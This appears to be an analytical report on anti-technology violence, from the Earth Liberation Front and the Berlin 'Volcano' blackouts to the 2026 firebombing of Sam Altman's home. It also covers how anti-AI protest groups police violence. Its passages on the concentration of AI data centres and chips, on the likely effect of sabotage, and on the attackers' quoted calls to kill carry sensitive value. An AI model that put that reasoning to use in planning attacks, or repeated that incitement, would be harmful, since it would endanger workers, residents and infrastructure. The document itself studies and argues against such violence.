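In May 2012 two anarchists shot Roberto Adinolfi, chief executive of the Italian company Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg. A cell of the Informal Anarchist Federation, a loose network of militants, claimed the attack, and a court convicted both men the following year. It is hard to see what the shooting could have achieved, because Italian voters had already rejected a return to nuclear power in a June 2011 referendum.

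### The Earth Liberation Front and the 5G fires

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) was a name used by small cells of radical environmentalists, some of whom also belonged to the older Animal Liberation Front (ALF). HSToday counts more than 189 arson and vandalism attacks by the two groups over three decades, none of them fatal. In one six-year period they did nearly $43 million of damage, more than a quarter of it in a single fire at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998. ELF members also burned university offices and laboratories because they believed scientists there were genetically modifying plants.

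The FBI's Operation Backfire, from 2004 to 2008, broke up the most active Earth Liberation Front network after a member agreed to record his friends. The Vail ski resort rebuilt and completed the expansion that the arsonists had wanted to stop. American farmers planted genetically modified seed on about a quarter of their maize land in 2000 and 86% in 2010.

Nobody died in these attacks, partly because ELF and ALF members took care to follow their groups' rules against hurting people. They may also have been lucky. If each of 189 attacks had carried a 1% risk of killing somebody, there would still have been about a 15% chance of no deaths.

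The people who burned mobile masts in 2020 had a much narrower complaint, based on the false theory that 5G, the newest kind of mobile network, caused or spread Covid-19. By early May arsonists had attacked 77 masts in Britain, and there were similar fires in the Netherlands and elsewhere. Many of the masts carried only older services, and one served a temporary Covid hospital in Birmingham. Strangers also threatened and assaulted telecoms engineers. British courts jailed several arsonists, and the fires gradually stopped.

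By 2024, 5G was available outside roughly nine in ten British homes and offices. The main setback to the British network came from the government, which in July 2020 ordered operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Ministers expected that order and earlier restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years in total, far longer than any delay attributed to the fires.

### Germany's Volcano groups

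The German attackers who call themselves "Vulkangruppe" (Volcano Group) are the most relevant precedent, because they are recent, have done enormous damage and have mentioned AI. *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin* (2026), the German government's answer to questions from Green members of parliament, describes seven attacks that federal prosecutors are investigating, from coordinated fires on Berlin's railways in October 2011 to the Berlin blackout of January 2026. The attackers used a different full name each time, such as "Volcano Group Shut Down Tesla". They could be one lasting group, several groups, or new people using a well-known name. Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks since 2011.

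In March 2024 arsonists cut the power to Tesla's car factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. Other companies, a clinic and private homes also lost power. The factory resumed production after several days, and Tesla put its losses at several hundred million euros. A loss of €300 million would be only about a third of one percent of Tesla's revenue that year.

In September 2025 a fire cut off about 50,000 homes and businesses around the Adlershof technology park in Berlin and did up to €70 million of damage, according to *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026). The attack isn't among the seven on the federal list, though it is often grouped with the Volcano attacks, and Lubrano attributes it only to anarchists. Investigators reportedly suspect four people aged 28 to 36, who are challenging in court the seizure of their phones and other devices.

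The worst of the attacks came on 3 January 2026, when arsonists burned power cables in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity in freezing weather. RTÉ's *Power back on in Berlin after longest blackout since WWII* (2026) reports that the blackout affected more than 100,000 people and was the city's longest since the Second World War. Engineers fully restored power five days later. The federal disaster relief agency sent 1,023 people and ran 22 large generators for hospitals, care homes and shelters.

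The group that claimed the attack said it was resisting the fossil fuel industry and the demand for power from AI data centres, but the attack mostly harmed residents. *Energiesektor im Visier* (2026), a warning to businesses from Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, lists damage to heating, telephones, public transport, hospitals and care homes, and mentions no data centres. According to the warning, the attackers admitted knowing that the blackout would affect uninvolved people.

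The fire's clearest political effect was on Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, whose handling of the crisis drew heavy criticism. He later decided not to lead his party into the September election.

People disagreed even about who carried out the attack. Some suspected Russia, but the group denied Russian involvement in a second letter. Another group using the Volcano name condemned the attack and denied any part in it. Federal prosecutors are treating the case as suspected terrorism but say they have not ruled out other culprits. In July 2026 Mandurino relayed a newspaper report that federal police had identified suspects, but nobody has proved a case against them in court.

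Attacks by others have continued. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that German police arrested a 48-year-old man in September 2026 over a series of attacks on power lines and substations. Officials at first said they could not rule out involvement by a foreign power, but letters found at the scenes described the attacks as part of the fight against fossil fuels. Federal prosecutors took over the case two days after the arrest, according to Abendzeitung's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026).

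In October a previously unknown group, "Kinder des Zorns" (Children of Wrath), claimed an arson attack on a Berlin business park. It said its targets were three companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026) reports that nineteen businesses lost their grid connection, but most of the disruption was brief because the network operator was supplying them from generators by nine that morning.

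### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Aim | Means | Harm | How it ended | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Protect pay and skilled work | Hammers, some guns | Over 1,000 machines destroyed; a mill owner killed | Troops and hangings | Brief pay rises for some; the machines spread |
| CLODO, 1980–83 | Resist control by computer | Arson, bombs | Equipment and files; nobody hurt | It stopped; police caught nobody | None visible |
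| Ted Kaczynski, 1978–95 | Bring down industrial society | 16 bombs | 3 dead, 23 injured | Arrest and life in prison | None visible |
| ELF and ALF, mainly 1980s–2000s | Protect nature and animals | Arson, vandalism | Nearly $43 million in six years; no deaths | FBI investigation | Some projects delayed |
| ITS, from 2011 | War on technology and civilisation | Mainly bombs | A killing attributed to it; several people injured | Activity faded | None visible |
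| Italian shooting, 2012 | Punish the nuclear industry | Gun | One man wounded | Two convictions | None; voters had already rejected nuclear power |
| 5G mast fires, 2020 | Stop an imagined danger to health | Arson | 77 British masts by early May | Prosecutions; the panic passed | Network kept growing |
| Volcano groups and the 2025 Berlin attack, from 2011 | Disrupt chosen companies, fossil fuels and, lately, AI | Arson | Hundreds of millions of euros; over 100,000 people affected in 2026 alone | Cases still open | Tesla lost several days; no lasting effect visible |

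### Lubrano's three currents

Lubrano groups today's anti-technology extremists into three currents: insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. All three regard modern technology as a threat to humanity's existence.

Insurrectionary anarchists want to attack the state and capitalism directly, without waiting for a mass movement. They think a technological elite is building a "prison-society" of total surveillance. They attack research centres, technology companies and infrastructure, and usually avoid killing. The Volcano groups and the Informal Anarchist Federation are examples. Lubrano (2024), a study of insurrectionary anarchism as a form of anti-government extremism, also finds a tendency towards conspiracy thinking.

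Eco-extremists, of whom ITS is the main example, believe they are fighting on nature's side in a war with technology. They do not expect a better society to follow. Because they regard ordinary people as parts of the technological system, they accept indiscriminate violence, and their targets have included banks, shopping centres and public events as well as laboratories.

Eco-fascists believe that technology weakens a supposed bond between a race and its land. Lubrano's example of their violence is the 2019 El Paso shooting, in which a gunman killed 23 people at a Texas supermarket.

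Lubrano finds four features common to all three currents. Their followers see technology as one "megamachine" that includes the people who run it, so they regard no part of it as neutral. They claim to defend nature and what is truly human, though they disagree about what that is. They expect a catastrophe soon, so waiting seems irresponsible to them. And they act alone or in independent cells, hoping to hasten the collapse of industrial civilisation, a strategy called accelerationism.

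The idea of the megamachine contains a contradiction. *Back to Basics* (Lubrano, 2025) examines the latest issue of *325*, an anarchist magazine that reappeared in 2025 after Dutch police had seized its server. The magazine's writers describe people as powerless cogs in the machine but also blame a small elite of programmers, politicians and entrepreneurs. If the system runs itself, shooting an executive achieves nothing, because somebody else will take the job.

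The magazine also recommends 3D-printed guns, despite its opposition to technology. Followers of Kaczynski object mainly to technology that depends on large organisations, rather than to tools that one person or a small community can run. A leading AI model is clearly the kind of technology they object to, since it needs chip factories, power stations and thousands of workers.

The three currents describe ITS and the recent anarchist attacks well but do not cover the whole history. The Luddites, for example, wanted decent pay rather than the end of industry. Kaczynski has admirers in all three currents, including eco-fascists, although ICCT points out that he wanted to overthrow the industrial system and did not advocate white supremacism. Lubrano mentions attacks on 5G masts while discussing the far right, but many of the 2020 arsonists seem to have believed a health rumour and had little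 wider ideology.

Eco-fascist attacks are the hardest to classify. The El Paso gunman chose his victims because he took them for Hispanic immigrants, and he did not attack any technology. Such massacres account for most of the deaths from anti-technology violence if they are included in it. Without them, the movement's attacks have mostly damaged property. Lubrano acknowledges that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database and that existing ones misclassify many attacks. Any generalisation therefore rests on the best-known cases, which are unlikely to be typical.

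### Do the patterns hold?

Since the Luddites, nearly all the attackers have acted alone or in small cells. As with hacktivists, small numbers help them avoid arrest. CLODO was never caught, Kaczynski evaded arrest for 17 years, and all the federal cases against the Volcano groups, including one from 2011, were still open in February 2026. By contrast, more than 100 men joined the Luddites' attack on a Yorkshire mill in April 1812, and sympathetic neighbours kept quiet about who they were.

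People acting alone and small cells can also produce a wave of attacks without anyone organising it. In spring 2025, a call on anarchist blogs to burn Teslas preceded attacks on dealerships in several European cities, including Rome, Berlin and Lyon. The attacks coincided with large lawful protests against Elon Musk, so the two were easy to confuse.

Attackers have usually used simple means, above all fire. Kaczynski is a partial exception, because he built his bombs himself and took seven years to kill anyone. Attackers who use simple tools can still plan well. The Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz says Germany's left-wing extremists know how to cause considerable damage in secret.

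Most attackers damaged property far more than they hurt people. Kaczynski and ITS are exceptions, and even the Luddites killed. Attacks on power supplies can also kill, because some people depend on medical devices at home. The arsonists of January 2026 cut power to hospitals and care homes in midwinter, and they could not have known that nobody would die. In 2022 anarchists in Grenoble targeted two electronics companies but left thousands of people without power.

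The attacks also generally had little lasting effect on the technology, with two important exceptions. One was the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm labourers in southern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Labour was cheap, so many farmers had gained little from the machines, and the threat of another riot was enough to deter them.

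The other exception is the nuclear plant at Lemóniz, near Bilbao. The armed Basque separatist group ETA bombed the site and, between 1978 and 1982, killed five people who worked on the project, including two senior engineers. Work stopped, the Spanish government froze the project in 1984, and the plant never opened. The violence probably contributed a good deal, but ETA was a large organisation with years of experience, the plant already faced mass demonstrations, and the government was cutting back its whole nuclear programme. The attacks did not end nuclear power in Spain, which opened several other reactors in the 1980s.

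An attack may have slowed a technology that kept growing afterwards, but nobody seems to have measured this for most of these campaigns. Any delay was too small to show up in the spread of power looms, computers, modified crops or 5G. Combs reports in *Anti-tech extremism* that Lubrano expects those who want to destroy technology to fail.

Swing suggests why most of them do. A business will abandon a barely profitable machine if keeping it is dangerous, but it will rebuild or move if the machine is very profitable. Its competitors usually have the same machine, and the state usually helps to guard it. Companies expect enormous profits from AI, and governments see it as vital to national power, so AI resembles the power loom much more than the threshing machine.

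### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI depends on far fewer sites than most of the technologies in the table. The Luddites faced thousands of frames in hundreds of workshops, and a mobile network has tens of thousands of masts. A few companies train the most advanced AI models in a small number of very large data centres, using chips from a handful of manufacturers. A successful attack on one of these sites could therefore do more damage to AI than burning a mast did to 5G.

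A technology can survive the loss of one site. Suppose a fire stopped a data centre that held a tenth of a company's computing power, and repairs took a week. The company would lose the equivalent of 0.7 days of its total computing, or about 0.2% of a year's. If the chips burned, the loss could last for months, but the company would still have its other sites, its staff and copies of its models, and competitors would continue their work.

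Extremists have noticed the importance of chips. In June 2025 an anarchist cell claimed an arson attack on Micro Resist Technology, a Berlin company that supplies the chip industry, and said it wanted to stop "the heart of the mega-machine". There is no sign that the attack affected the supply of AI chips.

The power loom took decades to replace handloom weavers, so a few weeks' delay hardly mattered. But AI models now improve noticeably within months, so a short interruption could make one company lose its lead, though a competitor would most likely take it. Sabotage in one country could also help developers in another, which a saboteur who fears AI everywhere would not want.

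The other major difference is the claim that AI could kill everyone. It isn't entirely new, since Kaczynski thought technology would ruin humanity, and the writers of *325* expect people either to die out or to merge with machines. But prominent AI scientists have also warned of extinction, while no comparable group of textile engineers gave such a warning about looms. A person can take the scientists' warning seriously without hating technology or belonging to any of Lubrano's currents.

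The belief that AI will kill everyone could make violence more dangerous. A Luddite who wanted higher wages needed his employer to stay in business, and an arsonist who wants to protect a forest can decide that destroying a building isn't worth killing someone. Someone who expects everyone to die may think almost any act is justified, even if it delays those deaths by only a few weeks. Lubrano reports that the man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly wrote of encouraging others to kill.

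The same belief also gives people a reason to reject sabotage. Kaczynski wanted to bring down a whole civilisation, and he thought no government could reform it. Someone who fears one particular kind of AI can ask for limits on a small number of companies, which governments could impose and enforce. Regulators can inspect a few large data centres far more easily than Parliament could have policed every workshop with a loom. An attack that moved the work to a less careful developer would leave the danger in place.

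## Physical attacks on AI people, offices and data centres

Since the start of 2025, attackers have set fire to a gate at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, power cables and building sites, and someone has fired 13 shots at a councillor's house. Not all of these attacks were about AI. The table lists nine incidents with at least a possible connection to AI or to the industries it depends on.

| Date | Place | Target | Act | Harm | Evidence of motive | Legal status |
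|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Berlin | Micro Resist Technology, a chip-industry supplier | Arson | No known effect on AI chips | Anarchist cell's claim against the "mega-machine" | No conviction known |
| September 2025 | Berlin | Power supply around the Adlershof technology park | Arson | About 50,000 homes and businesses cut off; up to €70 million | Choice of target; attributed to anarchists | Four reported suspects; no conviction known |
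| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Building site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre | Arson | Extent unclear | Anarchist cell's statement about surveillance and Gaza | No conviction known |
| 3 January 2026 | Berlin | Power cables | Arson | Over 100,000 people affected | Claim naming fossil fuels and AI data centres | Federal investigation; no conviction known |
| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | A councillor's home | 13 shots | Damage to the house; no injuries reported | "No Data Centers" note | No suspect named in mid-April reports |
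| 6–7 April 2026 | Around Bourges, France | Electrical facilities | Incendiary devices | Arms factories lost power | Anarchist claim against technology and war | No conviction known |
| 7 April 2026 | Pisa, Italy | Building site of a university technology centre | Incendiary devices | Extent unclear | Anarchist claim against technology and war | No conviction known |
| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Firebomb; alleged attempt to burn the offices | Small fire on a gate; no injuries | Writings and alleged statements to guards | Not-guilty plea to state charges; no verdict known |
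| 12 April 2026 | San Francisco | None established; near Altman's home | Suspected gunshot | No injuries | None pointing to AI | Two arrests for negligent discharge |

### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama was 20 and lived in Spring, a suburb of Houston. He attended community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria, Newsday (2026) reports. Prosecutors say he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, but no court has ruled on their account.

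*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, gives the most detailed account. It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on Friday 10 April, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. The device started a fire on top of a driveway gate, and he ran away. At about 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

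Police arrested him at the headquarters and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. Cameras had recorded events at both places. Several news reports put the two incidents less than an hour apart, but the times in the sworn statement are more than 80 minutes apart.

Hotel records suggest that he had been in the city for some days. He checked into a hotel there on 6 April, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* report cited in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). He spent the night of 8 April in Redding, more than 200 miles to the north, and returned the next day. The authorities have not explained the trip. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him.

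Police asked whether he had help, because the same records showed that an unidentified young woman had phoned the hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative could have made it without knowing about an attack. Maxwell reports no charges against anyone else.

### What prosecutors say he wrote

The document had three parts. According to Villalobos, the first was headed "Your Last Warning", carried Moreno-Gama's name, and stated that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. It also listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to board members, chief executives and investors at AI companies. The second was about the danger of human extinction from AI. The third was a letter to Altman telling him that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

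If the description is accurate, the writer had prepared for Altman either to live or to die, so he is less likely to have acted on impulse. He also wanted other people to read what he wrote. Villalobos says he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the attack. In another passage he writes that someone who urges others to kill "must lead by example". Lubrano connects this with "propaganda of the deed", the old anarchist idea that an attack can win followers by setting an example. On that reading, the fire could succeed without stopping OpenAI, but only if it persuaded other people to act.

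Months before the attack, Moreno-Gama reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview (Lubrano, *A Silent Escalation*, 2026). The word refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Moreno-Gama had joined the online forum of the campaign group PauseAI about two years before the attack, according to *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (Associated Press, 2026).

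This is unusually good evidence that AI was on his mind. Police found the writings on him, he allegedly sent a copy to people who knew him, and he had expressed similar fears long before. But the public has seen only extracts, and prosecutors chose most of them.

### The charges

| Case | Charge | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attempted murder (two counts), attempted arson and attempted criminal threats | 19 years to life in total |
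| Federal | Attempted damage to property by fire or explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

One attempted-murder count concerns Altman, and the other concerns a security guard at his home. The count involving the guard may be harder to prove because California law requires an intent to kill, and the published extracts from the writings are about executives and investors.

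The "firearm" in the federal case could be an incendiary device rather than a gun, because the law Villalobos cites covers both. In her statement, she doesn't mention the gun at the hotel.

The other federal charge applies only to property with a connection to interstate commerce. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that this law does not cover an owner-occupied home with no commercial use. The attempt on OpenAI's offices is therefore probably the firmer basis for the charge, unless prosecutors can show that Altman's houses were also used for business.

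Neither federal charge is a terrorism offence. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Some reports gave the impression that prosecutors had already decided it was terrorism. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), for example, reported that Missakian was treating it as domestic terrorism. The published extracts are addressed to the industry and potential followers, and contain no demand on the government.

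### Illness, belief and intent

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April. The judge called him a danger to the public, kept him in custody, and barred him from contacting Altman, OpenAI or other AI executives if he were released. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and the court ordered a mental health evaluation.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was in an acute mental health crisis and had a history of autism and mental illness. She called the case "a property crime at best" and accused prosecutors of overcharging a vulnerable young man to help a billionaire. His parents said he had never been arrested before and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder and that the victim's wealth made no difference.

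The defence can point out that the fire burned the top of an outside gate and injured nobody, and that by early May officials had not said whether Altman was at home. But a badly executed attack is still attempted murder if the attacker meant to kill. The alleged admission in the document and the alleged threat to kill people at the headquarters are evidence of that intent, and Ward will have to explain both.

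In July, Ward told the media that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. It would not automatically clear him, but in California a defendant can use evidence of mental illness to argue that he never formed the intent to kill, and can separately plead insanity.

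The court also heard that he has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, which lets a California judge suspend a prosecution for treatment and later dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. Ward had sought diversion earlier but said in July that she was not pursuing it for now. She would also have to convince a judge that he posed no unreasonable risk to the public.

Illness and belief are compatible explanations here. Ward says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, so both sides accept that he feared it. They disagree about why he allegedly turned to violence and what he meant to do. A psychotic person can share a fear with healthy people and act on it in ways they would not. If the crisis began shortly before April, as his parents' statement suggests, the podcast remark from months earlier matters because he may have been talking about killing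 executives while he was well.

Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, took a similar view of the attack before most of these details were public. He thought it was most likely the work of a disturbed individual but saw a parallel with the unrest of the Second Industrial Revolution. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, quotes him calling Altman "kind of the face of AI". That could explain why someone in a crisis fixed on Altman, whatever caused the crisis.

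The state court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which a judge would decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. No outcome appears to be public, and there is no sign of a verdict in either case.

### Gunfire two days later

Lubrano warns that the firebomb could inspire imitators. Some people online cheered the attacker on, including one who wrote that the attack "should be a nightly occurrence". An imitator seemed to appear in the early hours of Sunday 12 April, when security staff at Altman's property reported hearing a gunshot and a camera caught the number plate of a car as it sped off.

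The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting* (2026) says officers traced the car to a 25-year-old woman, detained her and a 23-year-old man, and seized three guns from a home. The police described the incident only as "possible shots fired" and a car driving past a residence, which they did not identify as Altman's.

Police arrested the pair for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly. That would be an odd offence to choose if they believed the pair had shot at someone's house on purpose. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated he was the target. A day later, Quiroz-Gutierrez still wrote that Altman's home had been "attacked twice in three days", but added that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted him.

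The evidence favours coincidence. No manifesto or earlier statement about AI has come to light, and the company with the most reason to worry about a second attack ruled one out. The shot made headlines because it was fired outside a famous person's house two days after a firebombing, and it might have gone unnoticed a few streets away.

### Indianapolis and other local officials

The note reading "No Data Centers" at the home of the Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre makes the motive for the 6 April shooting clearer than in most attacks on property. But the writer could have been someone who fears AI or a neighbour furious about electricity bills, noise or land. Lubrano says only that the shooting was reportedly linked to tensions over the project.

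Lubrano also cites the Indianapolis shooting, alongside Moreno-Gama's case, as evidence that people without ties to any ideology or network can commit anti-technology violence. That conclusion is premature for Indianapolis unless investigators know who the shooter was. Eight days after the shooting, Quiroz-Gutierrez could say only that "someone" had done it.

Threats are harder to count than shootings, because many officials never report them and police may not publish the reports they receive. One of the few well-known cases is in Saline Township, where alleged threats may have led the treasurer to resign without causing OpenAI to lose a building.

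That April, voters in a town of 12,000 people near St Louis voted out all the incumbents on the council after it approved a data centre, according to a Politico report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The vote was lawful and not an attack, but it probably changed local policy more than firing 13 bullets did.

### Fires in France and Italy

The clearest recent case of arson against a building intended for AI happened in Meudon, near Paris, in November 2025. An anarchist cell set fire to a construction site where Equinix, an American data centre company, was building what it called an Artificial Intelligence Campus, designed for the heavy power and cooling demands of AI training. The cell published a statement explaining its reasons.

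The attackers accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. As Lubrano summarises it, they argued that Equinix worked with the arms industry behind AI-driven surveillance and weapons used in Gaza and at borders. This is close to Anonymous Sudan's stated reason for flooding ChatGPT with traffic in 2023 and has little to do with Moreno-Gama's fear of extinction. The arsonists objected to who controls AI and what they do with it, so a promise to develop AI more safely would not have satisfied them.

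Five months later, anarchists claimed two attacks within about a day of each other. One targeted the site of a new technology centre for the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. The other hit several electrical facilities around Bourges in central France and cut power to arms factories. In both claims, the anarchists objected to war as well as technology, so the Bourges attack may have been more about weapons than computers.

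A few days earlier, Italian police had arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Ted Kaczynski. He ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled, where he allegedly shared guides to making weapons and encouraged attacks on major institutions. It had more than 200,000 followers, though most people following a nature-themed account presumably had no interest in violence. He is accused only of preparation, and Lubrano does not report that he had chosen an AI company as a target.

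These events, like the two shootings and the firebombing in America, took place between 3 and 12 April. Lubrano finds no coordinated international campaign behind the spring's attacks, though he thinks the attackers are converging on similar targets. The timing alone is little evidence of coordination, since the suspects and claimants range from anarchist cells to a lone student, and the last shooting probably wasn't an attack on AI.

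### How the counting rule changes the total

The number of "attacks on AI" depends on whether AI has to be the reason for the attack, the thing attacked, or merely something nearby. Applied to the nine incidents in the first table, the rules give very different totals:

| Rule | Incidents that qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI as motive: the evidence points to AI or data centres as a reason | Meudon; Berlin in January 2026; Indianapolis; Altman and OpenAI | 4 |
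| AI as target: the attack hits an AI company, its people or a site built for AI | Meudon; Altman and OpenAI | 2 |
| AI as bystander: an AI company's people or property are merely close by | Gunfire on 12 April | 1 |
| Any apparent opposition to technology or its uses | All except the gunfire | 8 |

Even the second row depends on what counts as one attack. Moreno-Gama allegedly threw one firebomb at two neighbouring houses and then went to an office, which could count as one attack, two or three. The same problem arises at Bourges, where the saboteurs hit facilities near three towns in one night.

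Counting attacks by target also includes some that had nothing to do with opposition to AI. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles burned several Waymo driverless taxis, which depend on AI, during protests against immigration raids. The count would also include Iran's attacks on data centres, which were acts of war.

Counting Tesla as an AI company would change the total even more, adding attacks in at least five European cities, including Toulouse and Dresden. Tesla does develop AI, and the anarchists who attacked its dealerships in 2025 saw it as a symbol of surveillance and of environmental harm disguised as green innovation. But with these attacks included, the total would mostly reflect anger at one car maker and its owner.

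Two later events are also hard to classify. Damage at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, in September 2026 counts by target if someone caused it deliberately. Clashes at a Microsoft site in the Netherlands that November are more doubtful, since a scuffle can break out at a protest even if nobody planned to attack the site. Neither event belongs in a count by motive without evidence of what the people involved wanted.

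Some attacks are connected to AI only by an analyst's interpretation. Saboteurs who cut French railway lines during the 2024 Paris Olympics complained about mass policing, and Lubrano suggests that this may have been linked to AI surveillance at the Games. The suggestion is reasonable, but a count that accepted such inferences could grow almost without limit. The group behind the January blackout in Berlin, by contrast, named AI data centres itself. That is better evidence of motive, though a group can add a fashionable grievance to a statement about something else.

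Scares and foiled plots should be counted separately from attacks that took place. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after the protest group Stop AI warned the company and the police about an expelled co-founder. The lockdown shows that the people involved were frightened, but no attack followed, so it shouldn't count as violence.

Nobody has a reliable total under any of these rules. The databases that Lubrano criticises often list even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Europol's figures don't provide a total either, because they group attacks by broad ideology. Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of the terrorist attacks Europol counted in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, but those shares include attacks unrelated to technology.

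This weakens Lubrano's claim that anti-technology violence is escalating. Four AI-motivated incidents are too few to show a trend, and journalists now look for links to AI that they might have missed five years ago. Attacks on famous people also get disproportionate coverage. A small fire on Altman's gate made news around the world, while the Bourges sabotage, which cut power to arms factories, got little attention. Lubrano may still be right, and the firebomb was more serious than most earlier arson because it targeted a person.

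### Who was hurt and whether AI development slowed

None of the nine incidents is known to have directly killed or wounded anyone, but that was partly luck. Thirteen bullets hit or came close to a family home, and a firebomb can spread to a house where people are asleep. The power cuts also put strangers at risk.

Most of the measurable damage affected people with no role in AI. The two Berlin fires cut power to tens of thousands of households, while the attack on Altman's property burnt a gate. The damage at Meudon may have been greater than at Altman's property, but Lubrano gives no figure.

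None of these attacks is publicly known to have interrupted the training or running of an AI model, though a company could keep quiet about a short delay. OpenAI's headquarters is an office building, and its models run in data centres elsewhere. The Meudon campus was still under construction, so a fire there could only delay future capacity.

Even Altman's death might not have slowed OpenAI much. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. The comparison is imperfect, because nearly all of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and a murder would have been far more traumatic. But others could have run the company, and rivals were ready to hire anyone who left, so killing one executive would have been a very poor way to stop AI.

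## How movements around AI raise or lower the risk of attack

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, had joined the online forums of two groups that campaign against advanced AI. Both groups forbid violence, and both had warned him. Critics say such groups' talk of human extinction drives unstable people to violence, while the groups say they give frightened people something peaceful to do.

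### Five movements and their rules

| Movement | What it wants | Main methods | Rule on violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A worldwide halt to the most advanced AI until it is safe and under democratic control | Legal protests, petitions, lobbying | Forbids violence and lawbreaking |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AI smarter than humans | Blockades and other civil disobedience | Forbids violence but allows lawbreaking |
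| Local opponents of data centres | No data centre nearby, or a less harmful one | Hearings, lawsuits, elections | No common rule |
| Artists' campaigns | Consent and payment for training on their work | Petitions, lawsuits, altered images | No common rule |
| Anti-Tech Revolution | An end to the modern technological system | Legal activism | Non-violent in its own methods |

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter calling for a pause inspired the group's name. PauseAI lets members use AI because it doesn't want them competing over who is purest, according to its *Values*. Members also lobby. In February 2026 they held a training event in Brussels that ended with a conference in the European Parliament, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

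Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, anyone who joins a protest promises to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and report threatening behaviour. The penalties in PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and a referral to the authorities. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, has stricter rules. Its volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence, its organisers turn away placards that show blood, and one volunteer at each protest makes sure nobody blocks the pavement.

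Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel over such rules. They wanted to break the law in protest, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." The group proposes that governments destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4, and eventually phase out any neural network whose training took more than a trillion calculations. A modern phone can do that many in about a second, so the limit would cover practically every neural network in use.

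Stop AI's methods are much milder than its aims. Members block the doors of AI companies and accept arrest. In the proposal, the group promises, "We will never turn violent," and says it will condemn anyone who does. It counts property damage as violence, according to *You can't trust violence* (2026), an essay by a campaigner against the risks of AI.

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explained that Stop AI's members would plead necessity, the defence that someone broke a law to prevent an imminent harm, and hoped the courts would then let them go on blocking entrances. But Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the organisers, went to jail in August 2026 after locking OpenAI's doors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). That month 13 students also occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, a protest that ended in arrests, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After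 Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

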